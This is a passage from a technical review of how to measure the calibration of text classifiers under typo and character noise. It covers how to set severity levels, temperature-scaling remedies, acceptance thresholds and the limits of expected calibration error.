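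Qiu and colleagues also measured how much each corruption changes an image, using a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical images. At level 3 the score is 0.37 for Gaussian noise, 0.50 for zoom blur and 0.58 for glass blur. Zoom blur did the most harm in their tests, even though Gaussian noise changed the image more, and glass blur was among the mildest corruptions. Two operators can therefore change the input by similar amounts and still differ a lot in how much they hurt a model's performance.

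### Aligning the levels

To compare operators, researchers need a common measure so they can choose each operator's settings to give level 3 the same value for all of them. There are four main candidates for this measure.

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the original into the damaged text, usually divided by the length of the text. It is quick to compute and measures the damage present in the final text, so edits that cancel out count as zero. But it ignores meaning. Changing "superb" to "sueprb" takes two edits in the standard version, whereas changing "not" to "now" takes one. Deleting "superb" and the space after it takes seven, about as many as three or four harmless swaps of adjacent letters.

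Embedding similarity is meant to capture meaning. It is the cosine of the angle between the two texts' embeddings, with 1 as the maximum. The trouble is that the result depends heavily on the model and the length of the text. Singh and colleagues report these averages:

| Texts | Operators applied | OpenAI embedding model | BERT | LLaMa 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
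| Film reviews | 5 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Sentences by English learners | 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| Sentences by English learners | 5 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.06 |

With the OpenAI model, a target of 0.93 would allow five operators on a film review but none on a learner's sentence. With LLaMa 3, no row would meet that target. Singh and colleagues suspect that LLaMa 3 performs poorly on short inputs, and its results improved when they joined up to ten sentences together.

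High similarity doesn't guarantee the same meaning either. One of the operators in Singh and colleagues' suite replaces words with synonyms or antonyms, and they acknowledge that their corruptions sometimes change what a sentence means. They interpret high similarity as robustness, but if "superb" becomes "terrible" and the similarity stays at 0.95, the high score would be a fault in the embedding.

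Human readability is closer to what a severity scale should measure. People who haven't seen the originals do the task on damaged texts, and the researcher records how often they are right. If readers get 95% right both when 60% of words contain a swap and when 15% of words are missing, those two settings belong at the same level. Testing readers takes time and money, and the result holds only for that task and those readers. But it doesn't depend on any model's tokenizer, and a researcher can set the levels once with a few hundred texts and reuse them for every model.

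The last candidate is the accuracy a reference model loses. For each operator, level 1 could be the setting at which the model loses five points, level 2 the setting at which it loses ten, and so on. This needs no human readers and puts all operators on the scale most developers care about. ImageNet-C also uses a reference model, dividing each network's errors by AlexNet's, but it does this after the test and doesn't use AlexNet to choose the levels.

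However, this method is circular. If level 2 is defined as the amount of corruption that lowers the reference model's accuracy by ten points, that model's accuracy curve is the same for every operator by construction, so finding that swaps and deletions reduce its accuracy equally would only restate the definition. The definition also determines much of the model's calibration curve. If its confidence stays at 0.90 while its accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.85 and then 0.80, the gap grows by 0.05 per level because the researcher set the levels five points apart. Models with a similar tokenizer or similar training data will partly show the same pattern.

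Despite the circularity, the method is useful for some questions, such as whether confidence falls more under swaps than under deletions that lower accuracy by the same amount. The definition doesn't fix confidence, so this can be tested. The reference model should come from a different family than the models under test, and the paper should also report the realised corruption rates. Accuracy losses need adjusting for the task. A classifier that starts at 90% accuracy can lose 40 points before reaching chance if it has two equally common classes, and 70 if it has five. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest this as one reason why the same corruption setting lowered accuracy about twice as steeply on five-class restaurant and shop reviews as on two-class film reviews.

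### Whether the correct answer survives

When corruption changes the correct answer to a question but the label stays the same, justified confidence looks like overconfidence. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the questions as it reads them, with a confidence of 0.90, but corruption has changed the correct answer for 20% of them. If the model's wrong answers to those changed questions never match the original labels, its measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and it seems overconfident by 0.18. Stronger corruption changes more answers, so this false gap grows with severity, as a real one would.

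The best-known danger is that changing a negation will reverse a sentence's meaning. Delaunay's typo operator leaves "not", "no", "never" and "without" unchanged, which prevents the most common reversals with almost no downside. But protecting four words can't prevent every reversal, since a single swap turns "untied" into "united" and a single substitution turns "now" into "not". A program could reject every edit that produces another dictionary word, but it would then leave out a type of mistake people often make, such as "form" for "from".

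The corruption program also has to protect numbers. One of Delaunay's test sets consists of invented emergency notes, in which a blood pressure of 68/40 marks a patient as critical. Another of his operators strips punctuation, which turns this reading into 6840 unless the program makes an exception for the slash.

Yadav and colleagues made the most detailed check on numbers. They tested models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, after swapping neighbouring characters at a severity of 0.15. A swap can turn 13 apples into 31, which makes the answer key wrong. Compared with the originals, only 46% of the damaged problems had all their numerals intact. A language model, LLaMA-3-8B, also read both versions of each problem and judged that the numbers and the question were unchanged in 28% of them.

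The two checks agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Given the pass rates, this means they agreed on about 56% of the problems, compared with about 52% expected by chance. The figures also imply that nearly half of the problems the judge passed had an altered numeral, even though its job included checking the numbers. Some of those alterations may have been harmless, since a reader can guess that "10,00" should be "1,000", but the judge probably missed many real changes too.

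Yadav and colleagues use both checks to argue that changed answers don't explain their results. The model got 33% right on the problems that the judge passed, compared with 37% overall. If changed answers were causing most of the errors, accuracy should have been higher on those problems. This is weak evidence, given how many altered numerals the judge missed. The numeral check is more convincing: even where every numeral had survived, the model's confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But they overstate the result when they call the answer key provably valid for those problems, because quantities can also appear as words, and a swap can turn "two" into "tow".

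Yadav and colleagues also contradict themselves on this point in the limitations section, where they write that their corruption leaves numerals intact so that answers stay well defined. That is true of their test with Wikipedia misspellings, which kept the numerals in all 400 problems, but not of the character swaps used for their main results. The 46% figure is more trustworthy than the general statement because it comes from checking the corrupted problems.

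The numerals also complicate comparing misspellings with swaps. Yadav and colleagues describe the misspellings, which changed 15.9% of words, as comparable in strength to swaps at 0.15. That is true only if 0.15 is a share of words. As a rate per character, it would damage 56% of five-letter words. The model solved 76.5% of the problems with misspellings and 37% with swaps, a difference they attribute to the surviving numerals. However, they report 56% accuracy on clean problems. Misspellings are very unlikely to have made the problems easier, so the two runs probably differed in some other way too.

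People do mistype negations and numbers, so a suite that never damages such important words will make models look more robust than they are in use. It may be better to allow damage to any word and then have people check which items still have their original answer. The researcher can report results for those items separately, or correct the answer key for the others.

The human check needs to match the task. Qiu and colleagues had ten people each review 5,000 damaged pairs of images and captions, and on average they judged that 99% still belonged together. This is reassuring for image search, where a caption with three typos still fits its picture. It is weaker evidence for a task in which the answer depends on one word. The sample also included pairs in which the image was damaged rather than the caption.

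### Where the scale should stop

Zaigrajew and colleagues left out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hid the object the model was supposed to recognise. When nobody can see the object, we learn little about the model from a wrong answer.

For text, the equivalent test is whether a person can still answer the question. Singh and colleagues count a corruption as preserving meaning as long as a person can equate the damaged text with the original. This standard is too lenient for setting the top of a scale, because recognising a garbled sentence next to the clean one is much easier than understanding it alone. Readers should see only the damaged text and do the same task as the model. The scale can then end at the last level where they do nearly as well as on clean text. The allowed drop is a matter of judgement, but the paper should state it.

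The stopping point will differ between operators. The ten-word film review is still readable with swaps in nine of its words, but deleting nine words leaves only one, which might be "superb" but is more likely to be something like "the" or "ending". The task matters just as much, since a long review can lose half its words and still be obviously positive, while an arithmetic problem can become unanswerable after losing one digit.

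Khomiakov and Frellsen raise the corruption severity to its maximum of 1. They print one film review at four severities and note that the corruption rapidly erases the words that carry its meaning. They test for a fall in accuracy, but even a perfect reader would become less accurate at the top of such a scale.

Unreadable levels can be useful for studying calibration, as long as the corruption has erased the answer rather than replaced it. If the text no longer contains any evidence, the right confidence is the accuracy of a guess, which is 0.5 for two equally common classes and 0.2 for five. A model that reports 0.95 on such a text is overconfident, but the same confidence may be justified if the text now clearly supports a different answer. Researchers who include unreadable levels should check for replaced answers first, and mark on the curve where human readers could no longer read the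 text.

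## Calibration curves for text classifiers

Text classifiers are the easiest language models to test for calibration under noise, because they compute a probability for every possible answer. The researcher runs the classifier on clean text and on each severity level, then plots ECE against severity. (Many papers use "calibration curve" for a different plot, which shows accuracy against confidence at a single level.)

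### Drawing the curve

Given a trained classifier and a labelled test set, there are seven steps:

1. Fit any recalibration, such as a temperature, on clean texts outside the test set, and freeze it.
2. Apply each operator to the same test items at every severity level, and save the damaged files.
3. Run the classifier on every file, and record its confidence in each answer and whether the answer is right.
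4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with several random seeds for the noise.
5. For each operator and level, compute accuracy, average confidence and ECE, and average them over the seeds.
6. Bootstrap over the test items to get an interval around each point.
7. Plot each operator on its own before averaging across operators.

Freezing the recalibration imitates practice, where a developer calibrates on clean text and the system then receives noisy text without labels. Refitting it at every noise level gives a useful second curve, which shows how well calibrated the model could be if labelled text with that much noise were available.

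Using the same items throughout means that a change in ECE can't come from an easier or harder sample. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), which compares training methods for language models, follows most of this design. It applies four typo operators at five severities to the raw text, tests every model on the same fixed set of corrupted examples, and reports each operator separately. But it averages over the five severities, so its tables don't show how results change with severity.

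The confidence in step 3 should be the highest probability the model gives to any answer. Some models also return a field called "confidence", but Delaunay found that in four of the five decision models tested, this field measures how concentrated the probabilities are. For a three-way answer with probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the field is only 0.632, a difference large enough to distort a calibration curve. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested Laya, an open model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. On the same answers, the ECE was 0.072 with the highest probability and 0.307 with the "confidence" field.

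Steps 4 and 6 address two sources of chance variation. The noise seed affects whether a typo lands on "superb" or "the", while the choice of test items determines how many hard reviews the model has to classify. To bootstrap, the researcher draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the ECE. After about 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw should use the same items for clean and noisy text so that differences between items don't affect the comparison. It should also keep all the noisy copies of an item together, because making five copies of each of 500 reviews doesn't increase the number of independent reviews.

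Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite test set, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. Khan and Misri estimated this floor by simulation. Its 95th percentile was about 0.05 with 681 answers and 0.20 with 25. The researcher should compute the floor separately for each severity level. It tends to rise as confidence drops from near 1 towards the middle of the scale, where the number of right answers varies more by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated model's ECE can rise slightly with severity.

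Step 7 is needed because errors can cancel inside a bin. If one operator makes the model overconfident and another makes it underconfident, pooling their answers hides both problems. Khan and Misri found this with two types of question. Laya was underconfident by 0.05 on questions with three to five options and overconfident by 0.22 on those with eleven or more. Its pooled ECE was 0.073, but the average ECE across question types was 0.143. Using a single temperature for all questions raised the pooled ECE to 0.173, because the types needed opposite corrections.

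### The first benchmark

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Post-hoc Calibration on Pretrained Transformers in Noisy Text Classification*, built the first benchmark designed to measure calibration on noisy text. They tested BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks:

- QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.
- AG-News sorts news articles into four topics.
- Emotion assigns one of six emotions to a Twitter message.

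The test texts were corrupted with four kinds of noise from TextAttack, at five intensities each. CharSwap inserts, deletes, replaces and swaps letters; in one message, it changed "sad and sorry" to "sMda and sorry". EDA does the same with words, and produced "pitiful and gloomy" from the same phrase. WordNet noise substitutes synonyms from the WordNet database ("pitiful and no-count"), and Embedding noise substitutes words with similar embeddings ("pitiable and apologise"). Two models, three tasks, four kinds of noise and five intensities give 120 noisy conditions.

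The clearest curve is for BERT on Emotion under character noise. The last column gives the number of altered words in Zhang and colleagues' 16-word example message.

| Nominal noise | Accuracy (%) | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Altered words in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.1 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0 |
| 10% | 83.5 | 0.099 | 0.096 | 1 |
| 20% | 67.8 | 0.220 | 0.215 | 4 |
| 30% | 51.6 | 0.291 | 0.284 | 6 |
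| 40% | 37.3 | 0.321 | 0.313 | 6 |
| 50% | 31.2 | 0.301 | 0.292 | 6 |

ECE at 10% noise is five times its clean value, and it roughly doubles again at 20%. If the model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, which puts average confidence at about 0.95 on clean text and 0.69 at 40% noise. So BERT's confidence falls by about 26 points over that range, while its accuracy falls by 56.

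ECE then drops from 0.321 to 0.301 at the last level, even though accuracy is still falling. This can happen because ECE measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, and the gap narrows whenever confidence falls faster than accuracy.

The nominal rates also overstate the differences between the top three levels, at least in the printed example. Raising the noise from 30% to 50% damages no new words and only slightly worsens the six already damaged. The message's emotion depends mostly on the word "confident", which by then has become "clonDdiet". Many readers would probably struggle to recognise it, so part of the accuracy loss at the highest noise levels may be unavoidable.

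Character noise lowered BERT's accuracy on Emotion more than the other three kinds of noise did, but the difference in calibration seems smaller. Over the five noisy levels in the table, ECE averages 0.246 for character noise and 0.217 for all four kinds together. If both figures come from comparable runs, the three kinds of word noise average about 0.207. Replacing words with rough synonyms would then harm calibration nearly as much as misspelling them, though the different kinds of noise aren't equally strong at the same nominal intensity.

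### Why a temperature fitted on clean text fails

Temperature scaling had almost no effect for BERT on Emotion, lowering ECE by at most 0.009 at any corruption level. The model was already nearly calibrated on clean text, so the fitted temperature was only 1.03.

Suppose a classifier choosing between two options has a confidence of 0.90 on noisy text, but only 68% of its answers are right. At that confidence, its two raw scores differ by 2.2. Dividing them by a temperature of 1.03, fitted on clean text, reduces the difference to 2.13 and the confidence to 0.89. Lowering the confidence to 0.68 would take a temperature of about 2.9. Clean validation data can't reveal this overconfidence, because it appears only once the text is damaged. The right temperature also changes with the severity of the damage, so no single temperature suits every level.

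However, the temperature fitted on clean text worked better on QNLI and AG-News, where it reduced average ECE on noisy text by between 34% and 41%, compared with only 2% and 8% for the two models on Emotion. The fitted temperatures for QNLI and AG-News were between 1.46 and 1.71, so these models were already overconfident on clean text. They remained overconfident on noisy text, so the correction still helped. Temperature scaling removes the overconfidence a model already has on clean text, but not the extra overconfidence caused by noise.

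Khan and Misri's results fit this explanation. They used a histogram map, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy they had observed for answers of similar confidence, and tested it on clean and altered text. The worst alteration was putting the whole text in upper case. They measured ECE separately for each question type and averaged the results:

| Model | Clean text, no map | Upper case, no map | Upper case, map fitted on clean text | Upper case, map fitted on upper case |
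|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya as released | 0.170 | 0.260 | 0.169 | 0.116 |
| Maya-v1, a fine-tuned version | 0.056 | 0.202 | 0.160 | 0.091 |

For the released model, the map fitted on clean text gave 63% of the improvement that a map fitted on upper-case text would have given. For the fine-tuned version, which was much better calibrated to begin with, it gave only 38%. As with temperature scaling, the correction from clean text helped more when the calibration error was already large.

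The distribution can also shift without any deliberate noise. Khan and Misri fitted separate temperatures for each question type on 33 versions of the model. This lowered the average ECE for 31 of them when the fitting and test items were randomly split from the same pool, but for only 21 when the test items came from a dataset left out of the fitting. A test on corrupted text should therefore take its clean fitting data from the same source as the test items. Otherwise the curve mixes the effects of the noise and the change of source.

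### Raising the temperature with the noise

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, transferable temperature scaling, estimates how far the noise has shifted the model's outputs and raises the temperature in proportion:

$$T_{\text{noisy}} = (1 + \text{shift}) \times T_{\text{clean}}$$

The better of their two versions measures the shift by entropy, which describes how spread out a set of probabilities is:

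$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is 0 if one option has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, 1.79 for six options, if all options are equally likely. The shift is the relative increase in entropy from the clean version of a text to the noisy one, averaged over all texts:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{H_{\text{noisy},i} - H_{\text{clean},i}}{H_{\text{clean},i}}$$

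Suppose noise raises the entropy of every text from 0.20 to 0.52. The relative shift is 0.32 / 0.20 = 1.6, so a clean temperature of 1.03 becomes (1 + 1.6) × 1.03 = 2.68. If an answer has a raw score of 4 and the other five options score 0, its confidence is 0.92 without correction, 0.91 with the clean temperature and 0.47 with the new one. BERT showed a similar change on Emotion, where its average temperature rose from 1.03 to 2.69.

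The main advantage of this method is that it needs no labels for the noisy text. The second version replaces entropy with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistical distance between the model's outputs on clean and noisy text. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) averaged over all noise types and intensities. Ensemble scaling, the strongest existing method in the comparison, mixes the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled probabilities, and equal probabilities for all options.

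| Task and model | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble scaling | Entropy version | MMD version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, BERT | 0.133 | 0.079 | 0.064 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| QNLI, RoBERTa | 0.135 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| AG-News, BERT | 0.083 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.039 |
| AG-News, RoBERTa | 0.080 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| Emotion, BERT | 0.217 | 0.212 | 0.164 | 0.076 | 0.155 |
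| Emotion, RoBERTa | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.177 | 0.068 | 0.163 |
| Average | 0.149 | 0.117 | 0.096 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

Dropout averaged 0.131. Zhang and colleagues report a 46% reduction in ECE compared with ensemble scaling, which is the mean of six reductions ranging from 31% to 62%. The reduction calculated from the two averages in the bottom row is 52%.

The gain depends on the amount of noise. For BERT on Emotion, the entropy version did about as well as ensemble scaling at the lowest intensity and much better at the other four. That makes sense, since mild noise barely changes the temperature.

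The formula is a rule of thumb, and the right temperature may not grow in proportion to entropy. For BERT on QNLI, the entropy version used an average temperature of 3.51 and the MMD version used 2.30. The MMD version had the lower ECE, which suggests that the entropy version softened the probabilities too much. The average of ratios could also be unstable. If a text's entropy rises from 0.01 to 0.51, its shift is 50, so a few texts that the model was very sure about could dominate the average.

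A more serious problem is that the formula compares each noisy text with its clean version, which a deployed system doesn't have. A developer could instead compare the average entropy of incoming texts with that of a clean validation set, but a run of difficult, correctly spelt messages would also raise the temperature. If clean and noisy messages arrive together, a single temperature for the whole batch will be too high for some and too low for others.

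The method only works if output entropy rises with the noise. On Emotion, entropy rose for all four kinds of noise, but by different amounts. Embedding noise led to the smallest increase in temperature, and ECE after correction was higher than for EDA or WordNet noise. This is plausibly because substituted words are usually ordinary words, so the model can misclassify the text without becoming less confident. The same could happen when a typo turns "filled" into "fillet". If the noise makes the model more confident in a wrong answer, the entropy shift is negative, and the formula lowers the temperature and makes the overconfidence worse.

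Other methods also have to trade calibration on clean inputs against calibration on noisy ones. For satellite images, *Beyond Accuracy* reports that using a Gaussian process as the classifier's last stage roughly halved ECE at high severity but raised it on clean images.

### Milder noise in 2026

*UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tests a method meant to change how a model processes uncertain text instead of adjusting its probabilities afterwards. The method runs a BERT-type model ten times with random parts switched off and measures how much each token's embedding varies. It then uses this variation to weaken attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens. The model needs no retraining, but it takes about 23 times as long to run.

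They applied 5% random character swaps to 500 sentences from the film review set SST-2, using a single random seed:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Noisy accuracy (%) | Clean ECE | Noisy ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.0 | 81.6 | 0.062 | 0.133 |
| BERT with UAT-LITE | 92.2 | 81.2 | 0.055 | 0.132 |

BERT's ECE more than doubled, and uncertainty-aware attention made almost no difference on the noisy text. One possible reason is that the method measures uncertainty in the embeddings, before the model has combined the tokens. If a tokenizer splits "sueprb" into familiar pieces, the embeddings of those pieces may vary no more than those of any other token.

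Delaunay found much smaller changes in calibration. The table shows the change in ECE, with 95% bootstrap intervals, for Tev1-0.8B, the smallest model tested. The model had to choose the relation between two sentences in e-SNLI and HANS, and the level of urgency for the invented emergency notes. HANS is a set of sentence pairs built to mislead models that rely on words the two sentences share.

| Content words with typos | e-SNLI | HANS | Emergency notes |
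|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.001 (−0.03 to 0.04) | 0.000 (0.00 to 0.00) | +0.015 (−0.01 to 0.05) |
| 10% | +0.008 (−0.03 to 0.06) | +0.060 (0.01 to 0.10) | −0.001 (−0.03 to 0.03) |
| 20% | +0.030 (−0.02 to 0.09) | +0.069 (−0.01 to 0.15) | −0.011 (−0.03 to 0.04) |

On e-SNLI the estimates rise steadily, but every interval includes zero. Typos may still affect calibration, since the data are also consistent with a rise of 0.08 at the highest level. These comparisons used about 150 items per dataset, and because intervals shrink with the square root of the number of items, confirming a rise of 0.030 would take roughly 400 to 500 items.

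The zeros for HANS at 5% probably come from rounding, since its sentences are so short that the operator likely left nearly all of them unchanged. At 10%, HANS has the only interval in the table that excludes zero. Even there, the typos harmed calibration less than the misleading sentences did, since the model's ECE on clean HANS was already 0.213. When the model had to answer yes or no, 20% typos slightly lowered the estimated ECE. Delaunay attributes this to typos breaking the word matches that had misled the model.

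Most of the disagreement between these studies comes from their units. Hossain and colleagues' 5% and Delaunay's 5% are not the same amount of noise if the first is a share of characters, which would damage nearly a quarter of five-letter words. It is more informative to compare levels that cost about ten points of accuracy:

| Study | Model and task | Noise | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in ECE |
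|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | BERT, Emotion | 10%, character | −9.6 | +0.079 |
| Hossain and colleagues | BERT, SST-2 | 5%, character | −10.4 | +0.071 |
| Delaunay | Tev1-0.8B, e-SNLI | 20%, content words | −10.0 | +0.030 |

If confidence hadn't changed, an overconfident model's ECE would have risen by about 0.10 in each case. The two BERT results are close to that, so BERT's confidence hardly changed with the noise. Tev1-0.8B's ECE appears to have risen less, but its interval includes both BERT figures. Tev1-0.8B was also slightly underconfident on the full set of clean e-SNLI items, with an average confidence of 0.848 and an accuracy of 86.3%. Part of the typos' effect may therefore have been to offset this underconfidence, which would not raise ECE.

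Larger models' answers changed less often. With 20% typos on e-SNLI, 17% of Tev1-0.8B's answers changed, compared with 8.3% for the 4B model in the same series and 5.0% for the 9B Nimble. Stable answers are encouraging for accuracy, but a model's confidence in them can still be wrong.

*Beyond Semantics* (2026) uses heavier noise, altering 5% to 25% of characters in online posts to test models that predict mental health conditions. At 25%, about three-quarters of five-letter words would have an error. However, the study measures uncertainty by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Adding the same amount to every confidence score would leave AUROC unchanged, so the results can't show whether the models became overconfident.

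### Acceptance thresholds set on clean text

Many systems use confidence to decide which answers to accept automatically and which to pass to a person. The developer picks a threshold so that, for example, at least 95% of the accepted answers are right. If noise makes the model overconfident, too many wrong answers will pass the threshold.

Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured how often a confidence threshold chosen for 95% accuracy falls short of that target on new requests. The models had to identify what a user wants from a short request to a voice assistant, in English or Portuguese. They were Laya, both as released and after fine-tuning, and Jev, a commercial model available only through an online interface. Brom drew 1,000 samples of clean requests and, for each, chose the lowest threshold at which a cautious estimate of accuracy among accepted answers was at least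 95%. The violation rate is the share of these thresholds that gave less than 95% accuracy among accepted answers on a separate set of requests. A rate of up to 5% was acceptable.

The noise consisted of keyboard typos in 5%, 10% or 20% of words, either alone or mixed with swapped words, missing punctuation and capitals, and missing accents. This gives six noisy conditions per language. The table shows the mixed noise with 10% typos.

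| Model and language | Clean accuracy (%) | Noisy accuracy (%) | Violation rate, clean | Violation rate, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0 | 93.9 | 0% | 15% |
| Jev, English | 96.1 | 94.8 | 0% | 75% |
| Laya as released, Portuguese | 73.2 | 64.6 | 18% | 98% |
| Laya as released, English | 81.6 | 74.4 | 1% | 18% |
| Laya fine-tuned, Portuguese | 97.3 | 93.9 | 0% | 100% |
| Laya fine-tuned, English | 97.3 | 93.9 | 0% | 97% |

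For the fine-tuned Laya, the thresholds failed in 11 of the 12 noisy conditions, with violation rates between 95% and 100%. For Jev, they failed in nine of the 12, with rates between 13% and 81%. Learn then Test, a more conservative way to choose thresholds with a statistical guarantee, failed just as often. Its guarantee holds only if the calibration data and the later data come from the same distribution, and typos change the distribution. Brom also writes that every system met the target on clean text, but the 18% for the released Laya in Portuguese contradicts this.

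These violation rates make small shortfalls in accuracy look large. The fine-tuned Laya gets 97.3% right on clean text, so a threshold can accept nearly every answer and still meet the target. Typos lower its overall accuracy to 93.9%, and accepting nearly every answer then misses the target. But as long as the accepted answers are at least as accurate as the rejected ones, their accuracy can't fall below 93.9%. A violation rate of 100% then means that nearly every threshold missed the target by about one point or less. Because the violation rate doesn't measure the size of each miss, a severity curve should also plot the accuracy of the accepted answers and the share of answers accepted.

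Jev is the most accurate model on clean text but has some of the worst violation rates, because high clean accuracy lets a threshold meet its target while rejecting few answers. In Portuguese, Jev's clean accuracy is exactly 95.0%, so a cautious threshold has to reject some answers, which leaves a margin for noise. In English, its clean accuracy is higher, so the thresholds need to reject fewer answers, and they fail five times as often. A developer whose application needs 95% accuracy could make the threshold more robust by aiming for 97% on clean text, but would still need tests on noisy text to choose the size of the margin.

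Brom also searched for the most damaging typos, an adversarial test that provides little evidence about typical noise. A single typo changed the fine-tuned Laya's answer on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests. Among answers changed by up to three typos, the median probability before the typos was 0.9999. In English, the model classified "open temperature" as a weather question with a probability of 0.9993, but classified "open temprature" as a request to play music. The probability of that wrong answer was only 0.33, so a threshold would have caught it. But the model assigned a probability of 0.92 to its wrong answer on a Portuguese request with one typo.

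Brom recommends including realistic noise in the data used to set the threshold. Noise in the training data also helps. When Brom passed half of the training texts through a random operator, accuracy on noisy Portuguese requests rose from 93.0% to 94.6%, recovering about half of the gap to the clean figure of 96.4%, with no loss on clean text. But higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration, and a model trained this way would need its thresholds set and tested again.

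## What calibration error shows when accuracy collapses

When Zhang and colleagues raised the character noise in their Emotion messages to its highest level, BERT's ECE improved slightly while its accuracy kept falling. From ECE alone, a reader would conclude that BERT's confidence had become slightly more trustworthy. The explanation depends on how ECE relates to average confidence and accuracy.

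### The gap between average confidence and accuracy

ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Write $w_m$ for the share of answers in bin $m$. If we keep the signs, the weighted gaps of the bins add up to the overall difference:

$$\sum_m w_m\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr) = \mathrm{conf} - \mathrm{acc}$$

ECE adds up the same gaps without their signs. A sum of absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of the sum, so

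$$\mathrm{ECE} \ge |\mathrm{conf} - \mathrm{acc}|$$

The two sides are equal when no two bins err in opposite directions. In the ten-answer example from the first section, the overconfident bin contributes 0.24 and the underconfident bin 0.04. The ECE is their sum, 0.28, but the overall difference is 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20.

Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019) prove an equivalent bound in a different form in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*. They multiply a model's average confidence in its wrong answers by its error rate, and its average doubt (1 minus confidence) about its right answers by its accuracy. The difference between the two products, which simplifies to average confidence minus accuracy, can't exceed the ECE.

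For a model that is overconfident throughout, the ECE curve is the distance between the confidence curve and the accuracy curve. A severity plot should include those two curves too, because an ECE of 0.30 can mean confidence of 0.95 with accuracy of 0.65, or confidence of 0.60 with accuracy of 0.30. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) marks the model's average confidence and accuracy with a cross on each of its reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence. With one cross per severity level, a single diagram could show how both averages change from clean text to the most corrupted.

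When some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, it helps to report the two kinds of error separately. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proves that for two-class tasks the calibration error splits exactly into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, and estimates each one. Reporting both parts preserves the ECE, which is their sum, and the overall gap, which is their difference.

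### Why BERT's ECE fell

If BERT was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. If it was underconfident in some bins, its average confidence is below that sum, and so lower than the table shows.

| Noise | Accuracy | Implied average confidence | Fall in accuracy from previous level | Fall in confidence from previous level | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
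| 0% | 0.931 | 0.951 | | | 0.020 |
| 10% | 0.835 | 0.934 | 0.096 | 0.017 | 0.099 |
| 20% | 0.678 | 0.898 | 0.158 | 0.037 | 0.220 |
| 30% | 0.516 | 0.807 | 0.162 | 0.091 | 0.291 |
| 40% | 0.373 | 0.694 | 0.144 | 0.114 | 0.321 |
| 50% | 0.312 | 0.613 | 0.061 | 0.081 | 0.301 |

At first, accuracy falls more than five times as fast as confidence. The difference between the two rates gradually shrinks, and in the last step confidence falls by 0.081 while accuracy falls by 0.061, so the ECE drops by 0.020.

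The drop is small enough that chance may have contributed. With 4,000 messages, each ECE has a standard error of about 0.008, so the drop of 0.020 is slightly under two standard errors if the sampling errors at the two levels are independent. They are probably correlated, because the same messages appear at both levels, and that makes the drop more convincing.

We should expect a turn like this near the top of any severity scale. Accuracy can't fall much below what a model would get by guessing, and BERT had already reached that point. Joy is the most common class in Emotion, with about a third of the messages in the public version of the dataset. A program that always answered "joy" would therefore get about 33% right, slightly more than BERT's 31% at the highest noise level. BERT's accuracy had little room left to fall, but its average confidence was still 0.61, far above the minimum of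 1/6 for six classes. Further loss of confidence therefore tends to lower the ECE.

ECE also fell with severity for the newer image networks that Hekler and colleagues tested, but only because corruption offset their initial underconfidence. BERT on Emotion seems to have been overconfident at every severity level. A plot of confidence and accuracy would distinguish the two cases.

### Perfect calibration without any information

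A model can have an ECE of zero and still be useless. Suppose it ignores the text, picks one of $K$ classes at random and always gives a confidence of $1/K$. It is right $1/K$ of the time, so its confidence equals its accuracy. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, describe a classifier that returns 0.5 for every picture in a set that is half dogs and half cats.

On text too damaged to read, a model that only guesses can achieve the best possible ECE if its confidence matches its accuracy. A model that still extracts some information from the same text and is equally well calibrated would have the same ECE.

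A constant confidence can also give an accurate model a low ECE. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) took an image classifier with 85.1% accuracy on ImageNet and replaced all its confidences with its accuracy measured on 10,000 separate images. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, far below the 0.026 achieved by temperature scaling, and accuracy didn't change. But because every answer now had the same confidence, nobody could use it to decide which answers to check.

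The constant confidence was detectable in log loss, which penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability and rose from 0.65 to 1.45. Most of the 1.45 comes from the wrong answers, because the method spreads the remaining 15% of probability evenly over 999 other classes. Chidambaram and Ge point out that several influential papers, including Desai and Durrett's study of language models, report only accuracy and ECE, which can't reveal a constant confidence.

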